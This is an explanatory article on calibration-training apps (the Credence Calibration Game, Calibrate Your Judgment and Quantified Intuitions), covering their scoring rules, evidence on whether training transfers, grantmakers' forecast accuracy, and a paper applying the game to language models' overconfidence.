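# Calibration training apps: the Credence Calibration Game, Calibrate Your Judgment and Quantified Intuitions

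## What calibration is, and how the Credence Calibration Game trains it

Calibration training is practice in judging how sure to be. A person answers a question, states as a percentage how likely the answer is to be right, and then learns whether it was. After many questions, the person can compare the percentages with how often the answers were right. People can rarely make this comparison in everyday life, because they seldom attach numbers to their opinions and may wait years to find out whether they were right. Calibration training apps ask questions with known answers, so the process takes minutes.

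Three such apps come from, or serve, the rationalist community (people who study how to reason better), the effective altruist community (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and the AI safety field, which overlaps with both. Andrew Critch and two collaborators made the Credence Calibration Game in 2012. Clearer Thinking built Calibrate Your Judgment for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2018, and Sage launched Quantified Intuitions in 2022. Much of the practice uses trivia questions, so the apps' value depends heavily on transfer, which means improvement on kinds of questions the user did not practise, especially real forecasts.

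### Credence, calibration and resolution

A credence is the strength of a belief, given as a percentage. Critch's beginner's guide, *Credence*, defines it through bets. You are 90% credent that Joe is at the party if you would rather bet on Joe being there than on a roulette wheel that wins 89% of the time, but would switch to a wheel that wins 91% of the time. You can find your own number by imagining a wheel that wins 51% of the time and raising its chance bit by bit until you would switch from Joe to the wheel. Because you compare two chances instead of deciding how much money to stake, your income and your dislike of risk don't distort the answer.

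Calibration is the match between stated confidence and success rate. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when saying 80%, and likewise at every other level. Overconfident people are right less often than their stated confidence implies, and underconfident people are right more often. Calibration applies only to a series of judgments. If someone gave Obama a 70% chance of winning in 2012, his victory doesn't make that 70% well or badly calibrated.

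Critch holds that most people are overconfident, and mentions experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure were right only 40% of the time. Many psychologists go further and conclude that people are irrational. *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, a philosophy paper, examines how well that conclusion is supported by studies with two-choice questions, which are among the most common evidence for it. It is fair to question the conclusion, since someone with misleading evidence can reason well and still be wrong more often than they expected.

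Calibration alone is a poor goal. Someone who flips a coin to choose between two answers, and says 50% every time, will be right about half the time, which makes them perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. The coin-flipper lacks resolution, the ability to give higher confidence to claims that turn out true than to those that turn out false. If two players each get 70 out of 100 questions right, one might say 70% every time, while the other says 90% on fifty questions and gets 45 right, then says 50% on the rest and gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second player's confidence levels help a listener decide which answers to rely on.

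### The game and its questions

Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made the game in spring 2012 as a project for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches practical reasoning at workshops. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) describes alumni who went into AI safety. The game's early players included users of LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning well. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

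The player sees a question with two possible answers, picks one, and chooses a credence of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thinks an answer is less likely than that should pick the other one. The game then gives outcome feedback, which shows whether the answer was right and how many points it scored. Every so often, it also gives performance feedback, a bar chart of how often the player was right at each level of confidence.

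Critch's overview, *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, explains that the game generates its questions from ranked lists. A list of rich people and their fortunes, for instance, yields many questions of the form "Who is richer, A or B?" The makers did not want to write questions by hand, because players would then start guessing at the setter's tricks instead of thinking about the facts. For the same reason, the wording reveals which list the names came from. A player told that both people were among the ten richest in the world in 2011 can't simply reason that Bill Gates is famous for being rich and so must be richer than someone the player hasn't heard of.

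The game uses questions such as "Which of these two is bigger?" instead of simpler true-or-false questions. Critch argues that most random statements about the world are false, so a quiz in which half of them are true might train people to believe too readily. When the question is which of two things is bigger, an even split is a natural starting point.

Many of the topics are deliberately hard. Users often felt they knew nothing about sports and wanted to answer 50% every time, but knowledge of other subjects, such as geography or history, can raise the success rate on such questions to 60% or 70%. One LessWrong player was right about 60% of the time when asked which of two American postmasters general had served first, by choosing the name that sounded more old-fashioned. Another found that his "50%" answers were right more often than his "60%" answers, and concluded that his guesses were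 better than he was willing to admit. Some players complained that the game was repetitive, had too much American sport, and included so many hard questions that it was difficult to learn to tell them from easy ones.

### How the score works

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into points. It is proper if reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. The game uses a logarithmic rule, which Critch derives from information theory.

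Imagine a listener who knows nothing about the question and gives each answer 50%. The player's report moves the listener to a new probability, p, for the answer that is in fact true. Moving from 50% to 100% would double that probability, and one doubling is one bit of information. For any other p, the number of doublings is log2(p/0.5). The game counts in hundredths of a bit:

score = 100 × log2(p / 0.5)

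Here p is the credence the player stated if the player is right, and 100% minus that credence if the player is wrong. At 80%, a right answer gives log2(1.6), or 0.68 of a bit, so the player gains 68 points. For a wrong answer, p is 20% and log2(0.4) is −1.32, so the player loses 132 points. At 99%, a right answer earns 99 points and a wrong one loses 564.

| Stated credence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if the credence is accurate | Average for a player right 70% of the time |
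|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | 3 | 9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | 12 | 12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | 28 | 8 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | 53 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | 92 | −100 |

As the last column shows, a player who is right 70% of the time earns an average of 12 points a question by answering 70%. If the player answers 90% instead, they win 85 points seven times in ten and lose 232 three times in ten, for an average loss of about 10. Answering 60% is safer but earns 3 points less on average than answering 70%.

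Players earn the most points on average by reporting their real chance of being right, whatever that chance is. If q is that chance and r is the credence reported, the average score is 100 × [q log2(2r) + (1 − q) log2(2(1 − r))]. Its slope as r changes is proportional to q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only where r equals q, so the average score is highest there.

The scoring rule also gives more points for resolution, which means separating the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The coin-flipper averages 0 points per question. Of the two players who each got 70 questions right, the one who said 70% throughout averages 12, and the one who separated the 90% answers from the 50% answers averages about 27.

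A more obvious rule would award one point for each percentage point of confidence above 50% and deduct the same amount for a mistake. Under that rule our 70% player would average 8 points by saying 70% and nearly 20 by saying 99%, so the best strategy is to say 99% for whichever answer looks slightly more likely. Doubling the penalties, which Critch also considers, would still reward misreporting. Anyone right more than two-thirds of the time should always say 99%, and anyone right less often than that should always say 50%. Critch thinks the change would make players only "very slightly dishonest", which understates the effect.

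Critch also gives a proper rule that subtracts the squared error from a constant, but he prefers the logarithmic rule because its points have a meaning and its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. A wrong answer at 99.999% would lose about 1,560 points under the logarithmic rule, nearly three times the penalty at 99%. Under the squared rule, the penalty would rise only from 7,301 to 7,500. Other designers have given up properness for a score that users find easier to understand, as Spencer Greenberg does in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018).

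A proper scoring rule only works on players who care about their score. One LessWrong user got his first six answers at 70% wrong, then saw his calibration improve so fast that he suspected he had been choosing numbers to even out the bar chart. A player whose 70% bar is too low can raise it by giving 70% to a few answers he is certain of. He earns fewer points than he would by reporting his real confidence, and he learns nothing about his own judgment.

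Feedback at the top of the scale is also slow. Another player had used 99% for 11 of his first 145 answers, and all 11 were right. But someone whose true success rate was 90% would get 11 in a row right nearly a third of the time, so those answers could hardly show whether his true rate was 99% or 90%. A player needs hundreds of answers at 99% to learn whether that confidence is justified.

### Critch's case for transfer

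The Credence Calibration Game is meant to train people to turn their feelings of certainty into numbers. Few people need to be calibrated about the relative wealth of billionaires, but trivia questions like this are a convenient way to practice. Critch thinks the game might help elsewhere because our feelings about events vary much less than the events themselves. An election, a party and a trivia question have little in common, but in each case a person consults the same sense of certainty, so they can learn how reliable it is.

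He suggests a player might discover, for example, that when they say 70% they are right 80% of the time if they feel nervous but only 40% of the time if they feel relaxed. He considered adding buttons for emotions to later versions.

The argument works only if the same feeling is about equally reliable in different fields, which it may not be. If near-certainty went with a 90% success rate in geography but 60% in politics, practice on geography would teach people to be overconfident about politics. One LessWrong commenter raised roughly this objection, saying that the conversion from feeling to probability probably has to be trained separately in every field, with only limited transfer between them.

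Critch wrote only that there was "some hope" of somewhat better calibration in other domains, and asked any social scientist who wanted to run the experiment to get in touch. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on calibration training, but the game came with no such evidence.

### Who used it, and with what result

Critch reports that CFAR used the game in its workshops, and that the physicist Saul Perlmutter, the philosopher John Campbell and the psychologist Robert MacCoun used it in their Berkeley course, "Sense, Sensibility, and Science".

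A LessWrong commenter, however, thought he remembered someone from CFAR calling calibration a niche skill, and as far as he knew it had never been part of the curriculum. Critch is the better witness because he helped make the game, while the commenter was recalling a remark. Both may be right, since instructors can have people play the game at a workshop without teaching a class on calibration. Still, it would be wrong to describe calibration practice as the core of what CFAR taught.

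Players disagreed about how much time the game was worth. One who had done a moderate amount of training thought it was fun enough for an hour or two. He said serious effort made sense only if the skill transferred, or if a person's job called for probability judgments often enough to justify training on those directly. A British player, who gave most of his first 200 answers at 50% and 60% confidence, averaged 12.6 points and was consistently underconfident. His figures had hardly changed after 400 answers, and he called himself a slow learner.

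The 2014 LessWrong survey provides broader but much less direct evidence. It asked ten factual questions, such as the name of the largest bone in the body and the country with the fourth-highest population, and asked how confident people were in each answer. Scott Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* was scathing about the outcome, reporting that respondents were badly underconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. When asked to name the best-selling computer game, people who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and people who were 100% sure were right 44% of the time. Alexander added that veterans of the site did no better than newcomers.

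Part of this pattern comes from sorting the questions by how people did on them. If you know that every coin in a bag lands heads 80% of the time, the right forecast for each coin is an 80% chance of heads. If someone then labels the coins that came up heads "easy" and the others "hard", you will look underconfident on the easy coins and overconfident on the hard ones, even though you made no mistake.

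A commenter on *2014 Survey Results* pooled all ten questions instead. This was very probably Dan Keys, a research associate at CFAR, because the commenter mentions having analysed biases in the 2012 survey, which Keys did. He removed unusable entries and accepted misspelled answers, which left 11,410 answers from 1,141 people. He then fitted a straight line relating confidence to success. The slope for the whole group was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, so an extra 10 percentage points of confidence went with an extra 9.1 points of success. On average, people expected to get 4.79 questions right and got 4.40.

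The slope was 0.96 for the 91 people in this sample who had attended a CFAR workshop. This is weak evidence that the workshops improve calibration, and weaker evidence that the game does. Keys ran no significance test on the slopes. The attendees chose to attend and may already have been better calibrated. People who were active in the community in person also had a slope of 0.96. Keys compared workshop attendees with everyone and gave no separate figure for people who had played the game.

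A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys surveyed 135 people shortly before a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year later. He gave the calibration questions to half of them before the workshop and to the other half after it, so that nobody would benefit from seeing the same questions twice. He found no significant miscalibration in the first group and no significant difference between the groups. Splitting the sample left little statistical power, as he notes, so he could easily have missed a modest improvement. The result is consistent with the suspicion that people who sign up for CFAR workshops are less overconfident to begin with.

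### A version for language models

In August 2025, Fang, Zhao and Cheng published *Credence Calibration Game*, a paper that turns the game into a set of prompts for large language models, which also tend to be overconfident. They first measured each model's calibration on ordinary test questions. They then had it play rounds of the game, giving it a running summary of its score, its average confidence and whether it was currently over- or underconfident. Finally, they repeated the test with a summary of the game in the prompt.

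They tested four open-weight models from 2024, all well behind today's best: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The models answered ten-choice chemistry and computer science questions from MMLU-Pro and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands of confidence.

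The gap shrank for every model on both tests. With Critch's logarithmic score, it fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. The comparison method, asking a model whether its previous answer was correct, reduced the gap by about 1 point on average. The best result was for the larger Llama model on TriviaQA, where the gap halved from 18 points to 9. The models remained very overconfident on MMLU-Pro, where the smaller Qwen model had the largest drop of all, from 64 points to 51.

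The models also improved in resolution, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, except for the two Qwen models on TriviaQA, which got worse. But accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points in six of the eight combinations of model and test.

Fang and colleagues also tried a symmetric score, in which an answer given at 90% confidence gains 85 points if right and loses 85 if wrong. This rule is not proper because, as with the linear rule, saying 99% gives the highest expected score for any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A model that was learning to maximise its points should therefore have become more confident. Yet the symmetric game reduced the calibration gap by an average of 7.4 points, close to the 8.5 points for the logarithmic one. Most of the benefit probably came from the prompt telling the model that it had been overconfident, rather than from the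 scores. The procedure doesn't change the model's weights, so the overconfidence returns when a new prompt omits the summary.

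## Calibrate Your Judgment: the app Open Philanthropy commissioned

Calibrate Your Judgment is a free web app in which people practise putting percentages and ranges on their answers to thousands of questions. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and risks from advanced AI, paid for the app and planned to train its own staff with it. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

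### Why a grantmaker wanted it

Grantmakers constantly have to guess what will happen if they do or don't fund something. Muehlhauser (2016) explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that Open Philanthropy often tried to put numbers on these guesses. Its staff had given one criminal justice campaign a 20% chance of success, and a certain kind of AI technology a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Forecasts like the second can take 20 years to check, so people can't learn much about their own judgment from them.

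Luke Muehlhauser, who was responsible for improving forecasting at Open Philanthropy, had recently attended a webinar run by Hubbard Decision Research, a firm that trains people in calibration. Two participants from other organisations seemed new to the idea and were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions, but both were perfectly calibrated by the last set. Muehlhauser found this "somewhat inspiring to watch", and concluded that a few hours were enough for people to learn a skill useful in many fields.

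Two people's results on one short final quiz are weak evidence, but he thought the research broadly agreed with them. A footnote to *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* quotes the firm's founder, Doug Hubbard, as saying that 80% of his trainees are calibrated after five exercises. Muehlhauser's most striking example was the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. When its geologists gave a site a 40% chance of having oil, drillers found it less than 20% of the time. The company had the geologists estimate the chances for old sites from its archives, then told them what the drillers had found. Afterwards, when they predicted a 30% chance, the company reportedly struck oil about 30% of the time.

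The geologists, though, practised on the same kind of oil sites they judged at work. Their success shows that feedback on the job itself can work, but it gives little evidence about whether a trivia quiz would help someone assess grants.

Seven months before Muehlhauser's post, Open Philanthropy discussed a possible app with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-created the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), he thought it could be valuable. He also suggested that staff practise on a large set of questions that would resolve within six months, some within one month, and noted that these need not be about political events unrelated to their work. This would have been closer to what Shell did. The app instead uses questions with known answers, which are much less relevant but give much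 faster feedback.

### How the app works

In mid-2016, Open Philanthropy hired Spark Wave, a company led by Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking, to build the app, and released it in December 2018. The project was a low priority for both organisations, and Muehlhauser (2018) recalls in *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* that work often stopped for weeks at a time.

The developers first hoped to generate all the questions by computer, which can produce endless arithmetic problems, or scatter plots from which users judge how strongly two quantities are correlated. But test users found questions about the real world more engaging, so Open Philanthropy licensed thousands of trivia questions from a commercial supplier. The finished app has all three kinds, plus questions about politics.

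Some of the app's questions are choice questions, in which the user gives an answer and the percentage chance that it is right. A user might say whether New York had a larger metropolitan population than Kolkata in 2016, pick the philosopher who wrote the *Republic* from a list, or type in the number of stars on New Zealand's flag. The rest are interval questions, in which the user gives lower and upper bounds meant to contain the true number with a set probability, such as 90%.

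The app scores each answer immediately. It also shows the user's average score over time and a calibration curve, which plots how often answers were right against how confident the user was. Users have to sign in so the app can keep this record.

Muehlhauser came to think the interval questions were the most engaging, and perhaps the best for learning, because users can work on one confidence level at a time. They were also the hardest to score.

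### Scoring right and wrong answers

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy, but Greenberg argues in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* that a training app needs more than this. Users should gain points only when they are right and lose points only when they are wrong, and a pure guess should score zero, so that they can tell at a glance whether they did well. The app should also limit how many points a user can lose on one answer, so that a beginner can recover from a bad mistake. He speculates that people, like dogs, learn faster when they feel each score immediately as a reward or a punishment. He bases the other requirements on tests with users, but gives no figures.

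The usual logarithmic rule breaks most of these requirements. The best possible score is zero, so even a right answer normally loses points, and someone who is 100% sure and wrong loses infinitely many. Greenberg's Practical rule shifts and rescales the logarithm and caps confidence at 99%. For a question with two options, it is:

score = 10 × log(p / 0.5) / log(0.99 / 0.5)

Here p is again the probability the user gave to the true answer. At 80%, a right answer earns 10 × log(1.6)/log(1.98), or 6.9 points, and a wrong one gives 10 × log(0.4)/log(1.98), a loss of 13.4 points. At 99%, a right answer earns the maximum of 10 points and a wrong one loses 57.3.

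These are the 2012 game's scores in different units. The game multiplies log2(p/0.5) by 100, and the Practical rule multiplies it by about 10.15. In *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, a right answer at 80% earns 68 points and a wrong answer at 99% loses 564, which become 6.9 and 57.3 under the Practical rule. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which answer is best, so the two rules reward the same behaviour. The older game therefore already met Greenberg's requirements for questions with two options. Both rules also penalise a wrong answer at 99% heavily, since it takes six right answers at that confidence to make up for it.

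The Practical rule does add an adjustment for questions with more than two options. With four, a pure guess is right 25% of the time, so the confidence level that scores zero moves from 50% to 25%. A right answer at 80% confidence then earns 8.5 points and a wrong one loses 9.6. Greenberg makes this adjustment by subtracting one constant from the score for right answers and a different one from the score for wrong answers. Neither constant depends on the confidence the user states, so the rule remains proper.

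Anyone running a contest without computers may want a simpler rule. *BitBets*, an EA Forum post, describes Greenberg's rule as logarithmic scoring "under the hood" and offers an alternative that people can work out by hand. Players gain 1 point for each bet they accept and win, but a losing bet takes away 1 point if it is the first, 2 if it is the second, 4 if it is the third and 8 if it is the fourth. Someone who is 89% sure should take all four bets, gaining 4 points if they are right and losing 15 if they are wrong.

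### Scoring intervals

Proper scoring rules for intervals already existed. A simple one for 90% intervals starts with a fixed number of points and subtracts 5% of the interval's width. If the true value lies outside the interval, it also subtracts the distance to the nearest bound.

Greenberg found that users disliked the results. They could lose points even when their interval contained the answer, and they got the same score whether the answer was in the middle of the interval or at its edge. Users who knew nothing and gave an enormous interval to indicate this lost an enormous number of points, although the natural score for "I don't know" is zero.

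His Distance rule fixes these problems, but it isn't proper, as he acknowledges. He accepted that cost to get scores that users would find natural. For a 90% interval, let w be the width divided by 100. If the true value lies inside, let a be its position, running from 0 at the lower bound to 1 at the upper bound. The score is then:

40 × a × (1 − a) / (1 + w)

If the true value is at the centre of the user's interval, the user scores 10/(1 + w), where w is the interval's width divided by 100. That is nearly 10 points for a very narrow interval and 5 for one that is 100 wide. The score falls to zero at either edge. If the true value lies outside the interval, the user loses 20r + w × r/(1 + r) points, where r is the distance to the nearest bound divided by 100, so the user loses very few points for a near miss. The app limits the loss to 57.3 points and widens each interval very slightly,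 so that the user still scores something when the true value is exactly on the edge. A second rule, for quantities such as the number of trees in the United States, uses the same formula but measures distances in orders of magnitude.

The following calculation, which is not in Greenberg's paper, shows what can happen when a scoring rule is not proper. Suppose a user thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If they answer honestly, their 90% interval is 5 to 95. The table gives the average result for that interval and two wider ones, leaving out the small allowance at the edges.

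| Interval | Chance of containing the true value | Distance rule: average points gained | Proper rule: average points taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 95 | 90% | 3.11 | 4.75 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| −10 to 110 | 100% | 3.49 | 6.00 |

The honest interval scores best under the proper rule, but under the Distance rule the user scores better by widening the interval to include values they know to be impossible. Widening moves the interval's edges, where the score is close to zero, away from the values that might be true, and the penalty for extra width is too small to cancel the gain.

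The problem gets worse when the user knows more. Someone who is certain that an event happened in the 1960s, but has no idea which year, would score on average about 5.5 points for an honest nine-year interval and about 7.6 for "1955 to 1975".

This may do beginners little harm, because most people start with intervals that are too narrow and initially benefit from widening them. But the score continues to reward widening after 90% of the user's intervals contain the answer. A user who tries to maximise the score will end up underconfident, with "90%" intervals that nearly always contain the answer. On interval questions, the share of intervals that contain the true value is a better guide to calibration than the score.

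### Reception and use

Hillebrandt (2018) announced the app on the EA Forum in *New web app for calibration training funded by the Open Philanthropy Project*. He reported that "some very smart people" considered such practice the most valuable four hours of rationality training available. He had enjoyed an offline version.

One commenter nearly agreed about the four hours, at least for people new to calibration, but complained that many questions were vague. He made up an example in the same style: "England out-scored France in 1982 by how much?" It doesn't specify the sport, or whether it means one match or a whole season. Another user suggested that vague questions might be good practice for unfamiliar subjects. The first commenter replied that he often couldn't tell what a question had meant even after seeing the answer.

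This matters more in a calibration app than in an ordinary quiz. If a user's interval misses because they thought a rugby question was about football, the miss is no evidence of how well they judge their own knowledge. Open Philanthropy responded in an update dated April 23 by removing hundreds of badly formed or confusing interval questions.

Open Philanthropy expected many users to find the app the most useful free calibration training online, but acknowledged its shortcomings. Muehlhauser thought most of the licensed trivia was either too easy or so hard that users had no basis for an answer. He suggested testing questions on paid volunteers first, and running large trials to find out which scoring rules helped people learn fastest without encouraging them to game the score. He also wanted to add questions about current events and real forecasts that the app would score once the outcome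 was known, which would have made the practice more like the work Open Philanthropy wanted to improve.

The app nevertheless became a standard recommendation among effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, put it on its website. The EA Handbook (2022) sets it as practice for newcomers in *Exercise for 'What could the future hold?'*. The exercise takes much of its wording from Muir (2019), who introduced the app on Clearer Thinking's site. It repeats Muir's claim that "various studies" show this kind of training can quickly make predictions more accurate, but neither text names the studies.

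### How accurate the staff's forecasts were

Open Philanthropy also recorded its staff's real forecasts, an experiment it began in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When staff members recommend a grant, they can add predictions such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. They later mark each prediction true or false.

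In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) reviewed the results. By March 16, 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 true or false. In the table, a forecast on the border between two bands counts in the lower one, so exactly 90% falls under 80–90%.

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
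| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The staff were well calibrated except in the top band, where only five of eight near-certain predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, the probability of three or more failures would be less than 1%.

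In later comments, Prieto looked for overconfidence across the whole range. He fitted a straight line to the ten bands and got a slope between 0.77 and 1.00 with 95% confidence, where a slope below 1 means overconfidence. This method gives the band with eight forecasts as much weight as the one with 151, so it probably overstates the evidence. When he pooled the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%, he found only weak evidence of overconfidence.

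Prieto also reports a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a true prediction as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and the staff got 0.217. In slides for a workshop in June, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, breaks this into parts:

0.217 = 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

The 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were, given that about half of the predictions came true. Resolution lowered the score by 0.037, out of a possible 0.250, and miscalibration raised it by only 0.004. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only from 0.217 to 0.213. By 2022, these forecasters were so well calibrated as a group that calibration training could have helped them very little, although individuals varied a good deal.

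Staff forecasts lacked resolution. Prieto passes on Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but resolution requires researching each question. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes, and Prieto wasn't sure that longer research would be worth their time.

The figures have several weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually also decided whether it had come true, and could unconsciously favour a flattering answer. 487 predictions were overdue for marking, many because the grant was still active, and they may differ from those already marked. Prieto also formed all his hypotheses after seeing the data.

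The review doesn't test Calibrate Your Judgment, because it doesn't compare staff who had used the app with staff who hadn't. The staff also received calibration charts of their own grant forecasts, which could have helped them just as much. Prieto's slides report that accuracy did not seem to be improving over time, even though the app came out partway through the period. This is only weak evidence against the app, because the mix of grants and questions may have changed.

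Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make such predictions, but it does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. The closest later evidence comes from GiveWell (2024), a charity evaluator that reviewed its own grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Of the 660 forecasts, 198 had results, and GiveWell considered its overall score reasonable. It also found that its staff and the organisations they work with were often too optimistic about how soon things would happen. A trivia quiz would be unlikely to reveal that habit, because it doesn't test how well people predict the time their own plans will take.

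## Quantified Intuitions: Sage's site for practising estimates and forecasts

Quantified Intuitions is a website with three practice tools. In the calibration game, users give ranges for numbers that matter to effective altruists. In Pastcasting, they forecast events that have already happened but that they haven't heard about. In the Estimation Game, they estimate quantities such as the number of piano tuners in New York. Pastcasting differs most from the older apps because it uses questions that people tried to forecast at the time.

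### From a forecasting platform to training tools

Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in early 2022, with Yagudin advising part-time. Their money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November. They planned to build a forecasting platform and pay a team of forecasters to answer questions that would help important research.

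Sage launched the site on September 20, 2022 with the post *Quantified Intuitions*, in which it said that the platform had turned out reasonably well but the pilot on research questions had not. Talented forecasters had little time to spare. Sage also struggled to write questions that were relevant to the main disagreements about AI governance and could later be marked true or false. For example, nobody could settle whether governments will take AI risk seriously, which matters a great deal, and the easily settled question of whether a particular bill will pass may reveal little about it.

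Lifland had come to think that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, was extremely important and that crowd forecasting was not a promising way to work on it. He left his full-time role in July. Sage turned to training tools, and Ho wrote most of the software within a few months.

Sage wanted effective altruists to be more comfortable putting numbers on their opinions. It had only anecdotal evidence, but it believed many still preferred words such as "likely" and "plausible", which readers can interpret in many ways, and it expected the problem to grow as newcomers joined the movement.

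### The calibration game

The calibration game consists of interval questions. The user chooses a confidence level and answers while a timer runs, and the game then shows the true number.

Many of the questions come from a set of flashcards called "Some key numbers that (almost) every EA should know". One question is what percentage of the world's population the 1918 flu pandemic killed. Sage later sorted the questions into decks by topic and added a new deck, "The World, then and now", about how life has changed over 200 years.

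Sage said that its game had less variety than Calibrate Your Judgment but a more modern design and, it hoped, more interesting questions for this audience. Even if users don't become better calibrated at anything else, they may remember some figures from the questions that are more useful in their work than rugby scores.

Sage's launch post gives no scoring formula for the game, but users can count how often their intervals contain the right answer. Twenty questions answered with 90% intervals are enough for a rough test. A well-calibrated person's intervals will contain at least 17 of the 20 answers about 87% of the time. Someone whose "90%" intervals contain the answer only 70% of the time will reach 17 about 11% of the time.

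Hauke Hillebrandt, who had announced Calibrate Your Judgment on the EA Forum, found the new game addictive and played for a few hours. He always chose 90% and used powers of ten as his bounds, so he answered the flu question with 1% to 10%. This let him play quickly, and his rare misses were so large that he remembered them. His method is good for finding gaps in one's knowledge but poor for practising calibration. Hillebrandt said he was almost always right, which means his "90%" ranges were too wide.

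He also suggested repeating the questions that a user had got most badly wrong. Sage preferred to show each question only once in the game, but the idea led it to build *Anki with Uncertainty*, an add-on for the flashcard program Anki. Users enter an interval before the add-on reveals the number on a card. According to Sage's LessWrong account, Sage Future, the add-on picks a confidence level at random from six between 50% and 95%. This prevents people from practising at only one level, which is what Hillebrandt did.

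### Pastcasting

Practising on real forecasts is slow. Questions that resolve sooner often seem less important and may differ systematically from long-range ones. Forecasting sites also tend to reward people for constantly updating their forecasts and reacting first to news, so a high score partly reflects how much time someone spends on the site.

Trivia gives immediate feedback, but Sage argued in *Introducing Pastcasting* that it trains only one part of forecasting, turning an intuition into a number. A forecaster also has to find comparable past cases, extend trends, consider opposing views and decide which news sources to trust. Sage named the Credence Calibration Game and Open Philanthropy's app among the tools with this limitation. It added that users of such tools usually have nobody to compare their accuracy with.

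Pastcasting uses resolved questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public forecasting sites. The user sees a question as it stood on an earlier date, researches it and enters a probability. The site immediately shows what happened and scores the user against the crowd's forecast from that date. Friends can answer the same questions at the same time and compare scores.

Users can do research with Vantage Search, a search engine that first looks for pages dated before the vantage date. These pages may have changed since then, so the tool also looks for old copies in the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of websites. The second step is much slower, and some users skip it and risk seeing a page updated with the outcome.

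The score is a relative logarithmic score. Sage doesn't specify the units, but in hundredths of a bit, as in the Credence Calibration Game, the formula would be:

score = 100 × log2(p / c)

Here p is again the user's probability for what actually happened, and c is the crowd's. The 2012 game uses the same formula with c fixed at 50%.

Suppose the crowd gave an event a 60% chance. The table shows what a user would score for four possible forecasts.

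| User's forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if the real chance is 80% | Average if the real chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | +22 | −42 | 9 | −3 |
| 80% | +42 | −100 | 13 | −15 |
| 90% | +58 | −200 | 7 | −45 |

The rule is proper because users can't affect the crowd's number, so that number raises or lowers their scores without changing which forecast is best. If the crowd was right, users lose more points the further their forecasts are from the crowd's.

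Even with immediate feedback, it takes a long time to find out whether one can beat the crowd. Suppose a user answers many questions like this one and is right every time that the chance is 80% and not 60%. The score varies so much with luck that the user would need about 75 questions before the average was two standard errors above zero, a common standard for ruling out luck. Most people have a much smaller advantage over the crowd, if any, and would need many more.

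### What users already know

Pastcasting can't work if users know the outcome. A button lets them skip any question they recognise, and Sage planned to show widely known questions less often. When a user asked what would stop people from pretending not to know an answer, Sage replied that it had no general solution and relied on users to be honest. It intended the tool for training and for competition among people who trust one another.

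Cheating matters little in private practice, since it mostly misleads the person doing it. Half-remembered facts are a more serious problem. One user often started from what he knew about the present and went wrong "in strange ways", because he remembered that something had happened but not that it had happened after the question's deadline. Other users will get a good score because they vaguely remember the result. In both cases the feedback partly reflects their memory, and they may not notice. The skip button can't fix this, since people press it only when they realise they know the answer.

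Skipping may also leave users with obscure questions, because important events get the most news coverage and users are most likely to know how they ended. One user complained that it wasn't very interesting to forecast which film had won a prize. He suggested that users rate the questions so that the site could show the better ones more often.

Some question descriptions included the outcome. A user who otherwise enjoyed the site found this in 2 of the 30 questions he looked at. He had trouble believing it at first, because he assumed nobody would include a question that contained its own answer.

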